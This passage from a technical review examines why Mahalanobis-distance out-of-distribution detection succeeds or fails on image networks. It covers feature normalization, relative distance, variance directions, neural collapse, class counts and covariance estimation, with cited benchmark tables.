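A lack of variation can't be the whole reason, because colour and pretraining also affect the result when every pixel in an image is the same. On a pretrained ConvNeXt, MD accepted every black, white and grey image but only 2.8% of images in a separate single-colour set. On a ConvNeXt without pretraining, it accepted every image in all four sets.

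MD++ scales every vector to unit length, so vectors that point in the same direction get the same score regardless of their length. The table shows how many of the 17 tests the detectors failed on four designs, with and without ImageNet-21k pretraining.

| Network | Pretrained: MD | Pretrained: MD++ | ImageNet-1k only: MD | ImageNet-1k only: MD++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B | 10 | 0 | 12 | 6 |
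| ConvNeXtV2-B | 5 | 0 | 14 | 6 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 4 | 0 | 16 | 15 |
| DeiT3-B | 6 | 3 | 14 | 15 |

Across the 39 networks Müller and Hein tested, normalization (MD++) lowers the average number of failures from 9.1 to 3.3. With MD++, 17 of the 21 networks pretrained on a larger dataset pass every test, but only two of the 18 trained on ImageNet-1k alone do, and both are ResNets.

Small feature norms can't be the main problem on the unpretrained ConvNeXt-B and DeiT3-B. The directions of the features must also resemble those of ordinary photographs. A user who picks MD++ for its good average performance on natural images would still need to test it on blank frames.

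### What normalization fixes

On natural images, SwinV2-B shows the benefit most clearly. Normalizing its features lowers MD's FPR95 on NINCO from 58.2% to 31.3%, below MaxLogit's 38.6%. The features therefore already separated most of the OOD images, but their lengths had kept MD from detecting many of them.

Fine-tuning can create the problem without any change of architecture or pretraining. Müller and Hein note that the augreg and augreg2 ViTs came from the same ImageNet-21k checkpoint but were fine-tuned with different learning rates and augmentation. One has a deviation score of 0.05 and an FPR95 of 31.3% on NINCO with MD, while the other has a deviation score of 0.14 and an FPR95 of 69.8%. MD++ shrinks the FPR95 gap from 38.5 points to 10.2. This is the best evidence for the explanation because the networks are so closely matched and normalization removes most of the difference without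 retraining.

The supervised contrastive networks provide another test, because their loss depends only on the directions of vectors and so does little to keep their lengths regular. On a ResNet-50 trained this way on CIFAR-10, MD++ lowered the average FPR95 from MD's 81.8% to 18.6%. On a similarly trained ResNet-34, it lowered the average from 78.7% to 17.6%.

On the 44 ImageNet networks, normalization lowers MD's FPR95 by an average of 6.4 points for both transformers and convolutional networks. If transformers generally fitted the assumptions better, they would benefit less than convolutional networks. The convolutional average excludes the contrastive ResNet-50, whose FPR95 falls by 51 points.

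Müller and Hein did not publish deviation scores for any ResNet, so we have no direct measure of how well the shared-covariance assumption fits the small networks on which MD has its poor reputation. The effect of normalization on these networks gives indirect evidence, which varies by dataset. With CIFAR-10 as the ID set, MD++ lowered the average FPR95 on a ResNet-18 from MD's 69.5% to 46.2%, which is better than MSP (56.4%) but worse than Energy (39.2%). With CIFAR-100 as the ID set, the average FPR95 fell only from 79.5% to 72.9%. Irregular feature lengths can therefore explain some of MD's errors on small networks, but most of the errors on CIFAR-100 remain after normalization.

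### What normalization discards

If irregular lengths are the problem, normalization should not help a network whose lengths are already regular. It did not help the two largest augreg ViTs pretrained on ImageNet-21k, where it raised the average FPR95 over the five OOD sets from 25.7% to 28.3% on the base-size network and from 21.0% to 23.9% on the large one. But it lowered FPR95 by 5.0 and 7.5 points on the small and tiny networks from the same recipe, so even augreg training doesn't guarantee that plain MD is the better choice.

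The slight losses suggest that the lengths contained some useful information. This is clearer in ResNets. These are the FPR95 values, in percent, for three ordinary ResNets trained on ImageNet-1k, averaged separately over the near-OOD and far-OOD sets.

| Network | Near-OOD: MD | Near-OOD: MD++ | Far-OOD: MD | Far-OOD: MD++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.5 | 65.4 | 32.2 | 43.0 |
| ResNet-101 | 73.1 | 58.7 | 27.7 | 33.4 |
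| ResNet-152 | 71.3 | 55.5 | 26.5 | 26.9 |

Normalization improves near-OOD detection by 10 to 16 points on all three networks, but makes far-OOD detection worse on two and leaves it about the same on the third. Feature length evidently helped detect very different images, though it made similar ones harder to detect. Plain MD had passed every synthetic test on these networks. Relative Mahalanobis distance did worse on average after normalization on all three, by 8 to 13 points.

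MD++ helped much less in tests by Janiak and colleagues, where it lowered MD's average FPR95 on twelve transformers by 1.2 points, against 6.4 in the larger comparison. They agree that varying feature lengths can dominate the covariance estimate, but find that partial normalization often works better than full normalization.

*MahaVar* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) adds a second measurement to MD++, the variance of an input's distances to all the class means. This improved detection on ImageNet on average across a ResNet-50, a Swin-B and a ViT-B. So even with normalized features, the distance to the nearest class leaves out some of the available information.

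### Does a good fit predict good detection?

Across the eleven networks with deviation scores, the score is almost unrelated to MD's FPR95 on NINCO. Their rank correlation is 0.07, where 1 would mean that both put the networks in the same order and 0 that the two orders are unrelated. EVA02-B and the pretrained ConvNeXtV2-B have deviations of 0.21 and 0.23, more than four times that of the augreg ViT, but MD's FPR95 on each is within a point of its FPR95 on the augreg ViT.

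The score is more useful for predicting how much normalization will help. Normalization cuts the deviation by half or more on only three networks, SwinV2-B, augreg2 and the CLIP network, and it also improves detection most on these three, by 21 to 27 points. The explanation predicts this pattern, though eleven networks are too few to establish a rule. The score's lack of correlation with MD's overall performance is evidence against the explanation.

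How well a Gaussian fits the ID features determines how often the detector rejects familiar images and how evenly it treats the classes, but not where OOD images land. A network's features can fit the model almost perfectly even if it gives fur seals the same features as sea lions. A poor fit may also hardly matter if most OOD images are far enough from every class to outweigh errors in the covariance. ConvNeXt-B without pretraining and ConvNeXtV2-B with it have nearly the same deviation, 0.22 and 0.23, but MD misses 64.6% of the NINCO images on the first and 30.3% on the second.

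## Which feature directions carry the signal, and what does class collapse do to them?

The useful directions depend on both the OOD images and the network. In small convolutional networks, OOD images that resemble the training classes stand out mainly along a few high-variance directions. Very different images also stand out along hundreds of low-variance ones. The Mahalanobis distance (MD) divides the squared deviation along each direction by that direction's variance, which gives all directions equal weight, so it detects very different images better. In at least one pretrained ViT, however, MD works best without the high-variance half of the directions.

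Neural collapse, the shrinking of each class's features towards their mean late in training, might explain why MD often does poorly on small networks. MD divides by the variances that shrink. The evidence is weak, though. MD does get worse late in training on one small network, but it also gets worse on a pretrained transformer, and transformers' features also collapse.

### Three experiments that seem to conflict

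MD is a sum with one term for each eigenvector of the shared covariance, so leaving out terms shows which directions a detector needs. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, ran this test on a ResNet with 512 features, using CIFAR-10 as the ID set and the house numbers of SVHN as the OOD set. They ranked the directions by variance and split them after the ninth, an arbitrary choice that put about 70% of the variance in the first group.

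| Directions used | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|
| All 512 | 93.92 |
| The 9 with the most variance | 88.09 |
| The other 503 | 94.05 |

MD detected unfamiliar inputs just as well without the nine directions that held most of the variance, but classification depended on those nine. A simple classifier reached 94.1% accuracy with the first nine principal components of the features, the same as with all 512, but only 20.5% with the rest, where guessing would give 10%. Kamoi and Kobayashi concluded that MD's strength comes from information that is of little use for classification. This contradicts the explanation given by Lee and colleagues, who had presented MD as a kind of classifier confidence.

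The two splits differ slightly, because the detection test subtracted the class means from the features and the classification test didn't. But Kamoi and Kobayashi also tested a detector that doesn't use the classes, the marginal Mahalanobis distance. This is the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all training features, and it is the term that the relative distance (RMD) subtracts. It reached 93.92% with all directions and 93.94% without its top nine, so the conclusion holds. The top nine are still useful, since they reach 88.09% on their own, compared with 93.94% for the other 503.

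If MD and the softmax use different information, combining them should improve detection. On a DenseNet, another convolutional network, a tuned marginal detector that used several layers had an AUROC of 97.7% for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. The softmax-based ODIN had 95.5%, and the two together reached 99.4%.

Ren and colleagues found almost the reverse on a Wide ResNet with CIFAR-100 as the ID set and CIFAR-10 as the OOD set. They compared the average size of each term for ID and OOD test images. The OOD images had clearly larger terms in the 120 directions with the most variance, but the two groups looked alike in all the others. In this analysis, MD had an AUROC of 74.98% and RMD 81.08%, both close to their main results.

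They also added directions one at a time, starting from the highest variance. The AUROC rose to 79.72% with 76 directions, then fell as they added more. When they started from the lowest-variance directions instead, leaving out the top ones lowered the AUROC. The marginal distance, which had worked well on SVHN, scored 52.88%, close to chance.

The third experiment used transformers. It comes from *Dissecting Mahalanobis* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, 2025), an earlier version of their 2026 paper. They measured the same difference between average OOD and ID terms, then computed FPR95 while adding directions from either end of the variance ordering. On a ViT-B/16 pretrained on ImageNet-21k, MD had its lowest FPR95 with only the low-variance half of the directions. Some of the other networks needed few directions to reach their lowest FPR95, and some needed nearly all of them.

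A large average difference didn't guarantee good detection either. The transformer BEiTv2 separated ID and OOD features more strongly after fine-tuning on ImageNet-1k than on ImageNet-21k, but its FPR95 was no better, possibly because a few extreme OOD images can raise the average while most others stay below the threshold.

### Near-OOD, far-OOD or the model?

The first two experiments used similar networks, so the OOD set probably explains some of the difference in their results. The house numbers in SVHN are far-OOD for CIFAR-10, while CIFAR-10 is near-OOD for CIFAR-100. The marginal distance helps check this because it uses no class information. With CIFAR-10 as the ID set, its AUROC fell from 93.92% on SVHN in the first study to 83.81% on CIFAR-100 in the second. It was only 52.88% with CIFAR-100 as the ID set and CIFAR-10 as the OOD set, so the ID set matters as well.

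Holding the ID set fixed at CIFAR-100 gives a clearer answer. Kamoi and Kobayashi also tested their tuned detector on a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, and on SVHN the marginal version reached 97.6% against 98.4% for the version that uses the classes. Class information was nearly worthless for telling CIFAR-100 from house numbers and indispensable for telling it from CIFAR-10. (The tuned detector draws on several layers, which makes the comparison imperfect.)

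The best evidence comes from testing several OOD sets on one network. *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance* (Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc, 2022) compared MD with the Euclidean distance to the nearest class mean. Euclidean distance doesn't divide by variance, so the high-variance directions dominate it. The figures are AUROC in percent.

| Network | ID set | OOD set | Euclidean | MD |
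|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | CIFAR-10 | Random noise | 98.8 | 100.0 |
| ResNet-101 | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 93.0 | 91.1 |
| ResNet-101 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 87.4 | 78.2 |
| DenseNet-169 | CIFAR-100 | Random noise | 99.0 | 100.0 |
| DenseNet-169 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 75.2 | 81.8 |
| DenseNet-169 | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 73.3 | 65.7 |

On both networks, MD detects noise perfectly but does eight or nine points worse than Euclidean distance on the near-OOD set. SVHN falls in between, with each distance doing better on one network. So the type of OOD image accounts for most of the conflict between the two convolutional experiments.

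A plausible reason is that a classifier spreads its features mainly along the directions that separate its classes. An unfamiliar animal combines properties of the training animals in unusual proportions, so its features deviate along those directions. A house number also causes activity that training images rarely cause, in directions along which features normally barely vary. The numbers of directions are roughly consistent with this explanation. The means of 100 classes span at most 99 directions, not far from the 120 that Ren and colleagues found, and the means of ten classes span at most nine.

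Visual similarity alone doesn't determine which feature directions carry the signal. *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features* (2020) applied Mahalanobis distance to MVTec AD, a dataset of photographs of manufactured goods with and without defects. A scratched part looks almost the same as a defect-free one, yet telling them apart required the low-variance directions. The detector compared each image with defect-free examples, so there were no differences between classes that a defect could resemble.

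Other transformers in the same study behaved differently, so the OOD set can't explain the ViT result and the model must matter. Janiak and colleagues had not fine-tuned this ViT on ImageNet-1k. It was trained to separate about 21,000 classes, and many of the distinctions it learned are irrelevant to the 1,000 ID classes. These would appear as large variation within an ID class, and OOD photographs may vary in the same ways. The top directions would then add noise without helping detection.

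Ren and colleagues similarly conjecture that fine-tuning removes disruptive features from pretrained networks. If they are right, a fine-tuned ViT has fewer useless directions than a ViT without fine-tuning or a small network trained from scratch, which would help MD in particular. Neither study tested this explanation directly.

### How extra directions drown a signal

The formula for MD shows why useless directions make detection harder. If the features of a class are Gaussian, the squared Mahalanobis distances of its ID images over $D$ directions have mean $D$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2D}$, because they are distributed like the squared lengths of standard Gaussian vectors.

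Suppose an OOD image deviates by five standard deviations in one direction and looks ordinary in every other. A detector that used only that direction would separate such images from ID images almost perfectly. In MD, the deviation adds $5^2=25$ on average. With 120 directions, ID distances have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{240}\approx15.5$, so this increase is about 1.6 standard deviations. With 768 directions, the standard deviation is 39.2, and the same increase is only 0.64 standard deviations.

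More directions can also help if the OOD images deviate a little in all of them. The last column of the table shows the case where OOD features have 10% more variance than ID features in every direction, which adds $0.1D$ to the average distance. The AUROC values use a normal approximation.

| Directions | Standard deviation of ID distances | 25 added in one direction | 10% more variance in every direction |
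|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 15.5 | 1.6 s.d., AUROC 85% | 0.8 s.d., AUROC 70% |
| 768 | 39.2 | 0.64 s.d., AUROC 67% | 2.0 s.d., AUROC 91% |

The two convolutional results can both be right because the low-variance directions carried different amounts of signal. Kamoi and Kobayashi found that SVHN images varied more than CIFAR-10 images even along these directions, so hundreds of weak signals added up. In the near-OOD experiment, these directions carried almost no signal, and including them only added noise.

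Ren and colleagues demonstrated the dilution with artificial data. They drew two classes in 1,024 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 0.25 in each dimension. The classes had means of −1 and 1 in the first dimension and identical distributions in the other 1,023. The OOD points had means of −3 and 3 in the first dimension, eight standard deviations from the nearest class mean, yet MD reached an AUROC of 83.13%. The arithmetic used in the table predicts about 83.4%, so dilution explains the loss.

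The noise can be larger in real networks because the terms aren't independent, and all of them rise and fall together when feature lengths vary between images. If the squared length of the deviation from the class mean varies with a standard deviation of 10%, this adds a standard deviation of about 77 to an MD with 768 directions, twice the 39.2 in the table. Scaling features to unit length may therefore help near-OOD detection partly by removing this shared noise.

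### What the relative distance cancels, and what it loses

RMD ignores deviations along directions that don't separate the classes, as in the earlier example with two features, so nobody has to choose which directions to leave out. How many directions remain depends on the number of classes, because the covariance of the global Gaussian is the shared covariance plus the spread of the class means:

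$$\Sigma_0=\Sigma+\frac{1}{N}\sum_c N_c(\mu_c-\mu_0)(\mu_c-\mu_0)^\top$$

If we rescale the feature space so that $\Sigma$ has variance 1 in every direction, the class Gaussians and the global one differ only along directions in which the class means differ. There are at most $C-1$ such directions for $C$ classes.

In the artificial data of Ren and colleagues, all but the first of the 1,024 dimensions contribute almost nothing to RMD, and the AUROC rises to 100%. An OOD point at 3 in the first dimension has a squared distance of 64 from the nearest class and about 8.5 from the global Gaussian, so its RMD is about 55, while ID points score near zero. On CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, RMD's AUROC of 81.08% is slightly better than that of the best partial distance, which required OOD images to choose the number of directions.

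Relative Mahalanobis distance (RMD) loses any signal in the directions that cancel when it subtracts the marginal distance. On Kamoi and Kobayashi's ten-class ResNet, RMD could use at most nine directions, and the marginal distance it would subtract detected SVHN with an AUROC of 93.92% by itself. They didn't test RMD, which appeared a year later.

On ImageNet the cancellation is less complete because 1,000 class means can span all 768 dimensions of a ViT-B's feature space, but directions along which the means hardly differ still nearly cancel. Janiak and colleagues report that RMD had a lower FPR95 than MD on 17 of 22 transformers for NINCO, the near-OOD set, but on only 12 for Textures, the far-OOD set. On the augreg ViT-L/16, switching from MD to RMD lowered FPR95 from 32.2% to 27.2% on NINCO but raised it from 20.5% to 29.9% on Textures.

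### How could collapse hurt a detector?

Small networks trained on CIFAR usually fit their training images almost perfectly, so collapse is possible, but shrinkage alone doesn't make MD worse. If every deviation from the class means becomes ten times smaller, the variances become a hundred times smaller and the distances of ID images stay the same. An OOD image whose features didn't shrink would get a distance a hundred times larger. Collapse should therefore make detection easier, unless OOD features also move towards the class means or the covariance no longer describes new ID images.

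A common worry is that inverting the covariance matrix will magnify small errors. This happens if the features shrink more in some directions than in others and the matrix becomes ill-conditioned, meaning its largest eigenvalue is many times its smallest. An error of 0.0005 hardly matters in a direction with a variance of 1, but it can halve a variance of 0.001 and so double that direction's contribution to MD.

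This applies to rounding errors and to any constant that a programmer adds to keep the matrix invertible. It doesn't apply to ordinary sampling error, because MD doesn't change when an invertible matrix multiplies all the features. For Gaussian features, the effect of sampling error depends on the number of features and images and not on how small the eigenvalues are. With $N$ training images, $D$ features and $C$ classes, the average MD of a new ID image to its own class is about

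$$D\,\frac{N}{N-C-D-1}$$

whereas for the training images it is exactly $D$. For the ResNet-101 in the table above, with 2,048 features and 50,000 training images, the excess is only about 4%. It would be much larger with a separate covariance for each class.

Memorization is a more serious possibility. A network that has fitted its training images can place their features closer to the class means than those of new images from the same classes. The covariance then understates the spread of test features. Suppose a network has 512 feature directions, and test images have ten times the variance of training images in 100 of them. The standard deviation of ID distances rises from 32 to about 144. An OOD image with 100 added to its MD would fall from 3.1 standard deviations above the ID average to 0.7.

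### MD during long training

The clearest case of MD getting worse as a network fits its training data is in genomics. Ren and colleagues trained a small convolutional network to sort 250-letter DNA sequences into ten classes of bacteria, and used 60 other classes as OOD inputs. The figures are percentages.

| Training steps | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | MD's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 88.59 | 82.20 | 66.19 |
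| 500,000 | 99.96 | 85.71 | 53.10 |

The classifier became more accurate on new sequences while MD's performance fell almost to chance. RMD's performance rose with accuracy and then levelled off, ending at 68.98%. Covariance errors in the shared directions, which don't separate the classes, affect both of RMD's terms and largely cancel. If MD had declined because of changes in the directions that do separate the classes, RMD should have declined too. MD's decline therefore probably came from the shared directions, through growing dilution, memorization or both. Ren and colleagues did not report how the covariance changed during training, so the curve can't show that collapse was responsible.

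The decline isn't limited to small convolutional networks. MD's detection performance also fell on a BERT model pretrained on DNA. When MD peaked, the model's accuracy was 82.62% on training sequences and 83.97% on test sequences, so it had not yet memorized its training data. Pretraining a transformer evidently doesn't protect MD during long fine-tuning. But on Fort and colleagues' ViTs, detection kept improving as CIFAR-100 accuracy rose.

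Maciejewski and colleagues provide a more direct test of the memorization account. For each class, they compared the distances of training and test images from the class mean, using Welch's t statistic, which divides the difference between two averages by its standard error. The averages over all classes were:

| Distance | ResNet-101, CIFAR-10 | DenseNet-169, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 8.9 | 5.7 |
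| MD, shared covariance | 8.8 | 4.5 |
| MD, one covariance per class | 40.1 | 15.0 |

Test images lie further from the class means than training images, as memorization predicts. But dividing by the shared covariance doesn't widen the gap, although it should if the low-variance directions were the most distorted. The gap is also small. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training and 1,000 test images per class, so a statistic of 9 corresponds to about 0.3 standard deviations if both groups have a similar spread. In the example with 100 distorted directions, by contrast, the average MD of test images would be almost three times that of training images.

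Mahalanobis distance was still the worst of the tested distances on both networks for near-OOD images. Dilution over 2,048 or 1,664 features can explain this even without class collapse.

### Does tighter clustering make detection worse?

Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, used CenterLoss to force class collapse. This penalty pulls each feature vector towards the centre of its class. Adding it when training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 improved classification but lowered the average AUROC from 94.83% to 93.66% over three OOD sets: SVHN, 50 classes from CIFAR-100 and random noise.

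The direction of the change supports the collapse explanation, but the effect is small and MD is only part of the score. Ray combined features from two layers, scaled them to unit length, and passed the resulting distance and two other measurements to a small network trained partly on SVHN images. CenterLoss could have affected any of these parts. Ray also cites Haas and colleagues, who found that normalizing features makes neural collapse happen sooner and improves OOD detection, which counts against the collapse explanation.

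There is also a theoretical reason to expect a benefit. Kim and Yoon derive their detector from collapse, which leaves an ID image close to one class mean and far from the others. In ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they observed this pattern for ID images after scaling the features to unit length, while OOD images tended to be far from every mean.

*NECO* (2023) likewise uses the geometry of collapse, in a detector that measures how much of a feature vector lies in the main directions of the ID features. With ImageNet as the ID set, multiplying this measure by MaxLogit gave an average FPR95 5.62% lower than MaxLogit alone on a pretrained ViT and 7.99% lower on a Swin. The detector also did well on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR, so the geometry seems useful for both transformers and convolutional networks.

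### Do small networks collapse more than ViTs?

Collapse could explain MD's advantage on pretrained transformers only if their classes collapsed less, or less harmfully, than those of small convolutional networks. The available measurements cover both kinds of network but don't establish such a difference.

*Quantifying the Variability Collapse of Neural Networks* (2023) tracked within-class variation in a ResNet-18 as it trained on CIFAR-10, and in ResNet-50s and DeiT transformers as they trained on ImageNet. The transformers also showed collapse, most clearly the two small ones with fewer features than classes. Collapse appeared on test images too, which weakens the memorization account, because a covariance that shrinks on both training and test images still describes both fairly well.

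*Understanding and Improving Transfer Learning of Deep Models via Neural Collapse* (2022) measured within-class variation at each layer of a pretrained ViT-B/32. The variation fell from the early layers to the late ones, much as in a ResNet-18, and was often lowest near the features that MD uses. Two methods that fine-tune part of the network left less variation there than training only a new linear layer. So fine-tuning makes a ViT's classes tighter, although it generally improves MD.

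Ordinary training may also stop well before collapse. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) found no strong evidence of collapse within the usual number of steps for a ResNet-50 on two image datasets and BERT on two text datasets. Its collapse measure differed by at most a factor of ten between training and held-out data. This isn't reassuring for MD, because a tenfold difference in variance ruined the detector in the example above.

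A ViT-B with 1,000 ImageNet classes can't reach full collapse. Kim and Yoon point out that placing $C$ class means at equal distances from each other requires at least $C-1$ features, and a ViT-B has only 768. The spread within each class can still shrink to zero, because this limit applies only to the arrangement of the means.

None of these studies uses the same measure of collapse on both fine-tuned ViTs and small convolutional networks and compares the results with MD's performance. It is therefore still a hypothesis that MD does poorly on small convolutional networks because their classes have collapsed. Testing it would require recording the within-class variances of training and held-out images along each feature direction, throughout training, for both kinds of network.

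## Does the number of classes matter?

The number of classes affects both kinds of detector, but there is no good evidence that it explains MD's success on ImageNet. With few classes, the logits depend on only a small part of the features, which should favour distance-based scores. Having many classes can lower MSP's confidence on familiar images, but it also puts the classes closer together, which hurts distance-based scores. In paired runs with 10 and 100 classes, MD's lead over MSP shrinks on some networks and grows on others.

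### Directions that don't affect the logits

The null space of the final layer is the set of directions along which features can change without affecting any logit. With $d$ features and $C$ classes, it has at least $d-C$ dimensions. A ResNet-18 has 512 features, so its null space has at least 502 dimensions with ten classes and 412 with 100. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet has 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, which leaves at least 1,048 dimensions. A ViT-B/16 has 768 features for the same 1,000 classes, so it may have no such directions.

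*Outlier Detection through Null Space Analysis of Neural Networks* (2020) proposed a detector based on this, called NuSA. It measures how much of a feature vector's length lies in directions that do affect the logits:

$$\text{NuSA}(z)=\frac{\lVert z_W\rVert}{\lVert z\rVert}$$

Here $z_W$ is the projection of $z$ onto the space that the class weight vectors span, and a low score means the input is unfamiliar. In *ViM*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) tested NuSA on a BiT ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet-1k. NuSA reached an AUROC of 95.50% on photographs of textures, compared with 86.92% for the best score they computed from logits or probabilities.

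This argument doesn't apply to a ViT-B/16 on ImageNet. If its 1,000 weight vectors span all 768 dimensions, the logits determine the features $z$ exactly, so MD could be computed from the logits alone. MaxLogit and Energy still lose information, but only because they reduce 1,000 logits to one number. The null space therefore can't explain why MD beats them on such a network. If the null space were the explanation, MD should also have its largest advantage on CIFAR-10 networks, where it often does badly.

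The size of the null space might still explain differences between ImageNet networks. Wang and colleagues tested six of these networks and obtained the following average AUROC percentages over four OOD sets.

| Network | Features | Pretrained on ImageNet-21k | MaxLogit | MD | MD's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepVGG-B3 | 2,560 | no | 77.56 | 86.07 | 8.51 |
| ResNet-50d | 2,048 | no | 75.39 | 88.33 | 12.94 |
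| BiT ResNet-101 | 2,048 | no | 79.27 | 86.62 | 7.35 |
| Swin-B | 1,024 | yes | 88.40 | 92.16 | 3.76 |
| ViT-B/16 | 768 | yes | 94.57 | 96.02 | 1.45 |
| DeiT-B | 768 | no | 76.79 | 85.03 | 8.24 |

Pretraining explains MD's two small leads better than the number of features does. Both are on the networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k, which usually helps MaxLogit more than MD. MD has large leads on the three convolutional networks, which have far more features than classes, but its lead is just as large on DeiT-B, which has fewer features than classes.

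MD's advantage on the BiT network also depends on the OOD images. It beats MaxLogit by almost 16 points on textures and 17 on ImageNet-O, but loses by about one point on plants and almost three on the varied photographs of OpenImage-O. Wang and colleagues found that texture images had by far the largest feature components outside the main directions of the training data, and plant images the smallest.

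### Confidence with many classes

Adding classes lowers softmax confidence substantially only if some of the new classes get high logits. Suppose an image has a logit of 10 for its correct class and 0 for every other. The softmax confidence is 99.96% with ten classes and still 95.7% with 1,000. If two of the 1,000 classes resemble the correct one and get logits of 9, the confidence falls to 56%, although MaxLogit is 10 in all three cases.

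The results of Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that similarity between classes matters more than their number. On a ResNet-50 with the 1,000 ImageNet classes, replacing MSP with MaxLogit raised average AUROC from 85.2% to 87.2%. The gain was almost ten points with only 365 scene classes. The two averages cover different OOD sets, but both include textures, where the gain was also larger for scenes (65% to 79%) than for ImageNet (80% to 87%).

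Wang and colleagues tested a score that should undo this spreading of probability. They sorted the ImageNet classes into eight broad groups, such as animals and plants, added up the softmax probabilities within each group, and used the largest sum as the score. An image of a terrier whose probability is split between several breeds would still score high, because all the breeds are in the animal group. On the BiT network, this raised the average AUROC from MSP's 77.25% to only 79.23%, far below MD's 86.62%. On the ViT, it made almost no difference.

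Spreading probability over similar classes therefore seems to explain only a small part of MD's lead over MSP on BiT. The test isn't conclusive, because an unfamiliar animal would also get a high total probability across the animal classes. Narrower groups of classes might work better.

### Less room between the classes

With more classes, an OOD input is more likely to lie near one of the class means. *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection* (2021) analyses Gaussian classes whose means are equally far from one another and from the centre of the OOD inputs. In this arrangement, the gap between the average ID and OOD scores shrinks as the number of classes grows. The proof uses a score that sums contributions from all classes, while MD uses only the nearest class, but the same arrangement is also hard for MD.

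Suppose there are 1,024 features with a variance of 1 in every direction, and each class mean lies 8 units from the OOD centre, in a direction at right angles to the others. On average, the squared distance from an OOD input to any particular class mean is 64 more than the squared distance from an ID image to its own class mean. But random variation moves each OOD input closer to some means than to others, and MD uses only the smallest distance.

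| Classes | Average MD of OOD inputs above that of ID images | Approximate AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 39 | 73% |
| 100 | 24 | 65% |
| 1,000 | 12 | 57% |

Real classes aren't arranged this regularly, so which classes are in the training set also matters. For example, the fur seals that MD accepted on NINCO resembled sea lions, and a random selection of 50 ImageNet classes would include sea lions only one time in twenty.

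An input close to a class mean usually also gets a high logit for that class, so crowding is likely to make all the detectors do worse and doesn't necessarily favour logit-based scores.

### Enough images for a covariance matrix

A covariance matrix for 768 features has $768\times769/2=295{,}296$ distinct entries. A single class has too few images to estimate them all, so MD pools the images of all classes. Sampling error makes the average MD of new ID images higher than that of the training images. The table shows the approximate size of this increase with one shared covariance and with a separate covariance for each class.

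| ID set | Features | Images per class | Increase, shared | Increase, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 512 | 5,000 | 1% | 11% |
| CIFAR-100 | 512 | 500 | 1% | matrix not invertible |
| ImageNet-1k | 768 | about 1,200 | 0.1% | 180% |

The shared covariance is accurate enough in all three cases, so sampling error can't explain why MD does worse on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. A separate covariance for each class is practical only on CIFAR-10.

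A shared covariance matrix fits each class less well if the classes' own covariances differ. Linderman, Chen and Linderman (2025), in *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection*, compared the covariance matrices of all pairs of ImageNet classes on a ViT-B/16 trained with the DeiT recipe. The matrices differed more than sampling error alone would produce. A class with above-average variance in one direction also tended to have above-average variance in most others, which is consistent with the differences in feature length that Müller and Hein found.

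Linderman and colleagues therefore proposed a hierarchical model as a compromise. Each class has its own covariance, but a prior distribution pulls it towards the shared one. They estimate the strength of the pull from the training data. An infinitely strong pull gives the shared covariance, and a very weak one gives separate covariances.

The full version of the model estimates a covariance matrix for each class, or about 295 million entries for ImageNet. A simpler version, called coupled diagonal, estimates only one variance per feature and class, plus a factor that scales all of a class's variances together. The next table gives the AUROC of both versions, in percent, on near-OOD and far-OOD sets, using a ResNet-18 for CIFAR and the ViT for ImageNet.

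| Score | CIFAR-10: near | far | CIFAR-100: near | far | ImageNet: near | far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.36 | 91.80 | 80.33 | 78.88 | 75.80 | 86.30 |
| MD | 85.41 | 90.15 | 58.86 | 69.29 | 78.97 | 92.57 |
| RMD | 89.83 | 92.42 | 80.17 | 82.97 | 80.03 | 92.59 |
| Hierarchical, full | 90.63 | 93.50 | 79.22 | 81.20 | 70.66 | 86.31 |
| Hierarchical, coupled diagonal | 88.30 | 90.70 | 78.05 | 79.29 | 80.98 | 90.72 |

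RMD is the right baseline here because Linderman and colleagues prove that their model gives nearly the same scores as RMD when all classes share a covariance. The full version beats RMD only on CIFAR-10, the dataset with the most images per class. On ImageNet it does nine points worse on near-OOD images, and its detection stopped improving beyond about 128 feature dimensions. The coupled version gains one point on ImageNet's near-OOD sets but loses almost two on the far-OOD sets. Modelling the differences in covariance between classes therefore helps little, even on a network where those differences are clear.

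### Ten classes against a hundred

The CIFAR results of Fort and colleagues allow a comparison of ten classes with 100 on the same pretrained networks. In the table, the lead is MD's AUROC minus MSP's, in points. The other columns give the share of MSP's ranking errors that MD removes. A ranking error is an ID–OOD pair in which the OOD image gets the more familiar score.

| Network | 10 classes: lead | Errors removed | 100 classes: lead | Errors removed |
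|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT ResNet-50 | 9.7 | 68% | 0.6 | 3% |
| BiT ResNet-101, three times wider | 9.2 | 63% | 6.4 | 39% |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.7 | 32% | 3.6 | 45% |
| ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 combined | 0.8 | 34% | 4.2 | 52% |
| MLP-Mixer-B/16 | 1.6 | 42% | 5.1 | 52% |

MD's lead over MSP is larger with ten classes on both BiT networks, as the null-space argument predicts, but larger with 100 classes on the other three networks. Part of the increase on the ViT is a ceiling effect, since MD could gain at most 2.3 points over MSP with ten classes. The share of errors that MD removes accounts for this ceiling, and it also rises with 100 classes on the ViT, but much less than the lead does.

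The paired runs can't isolate the effect of the number of classes, because they also swap the ID and OOD sets, and CIFAR-100 has a tenth as many training images per class as CIFAR-10.

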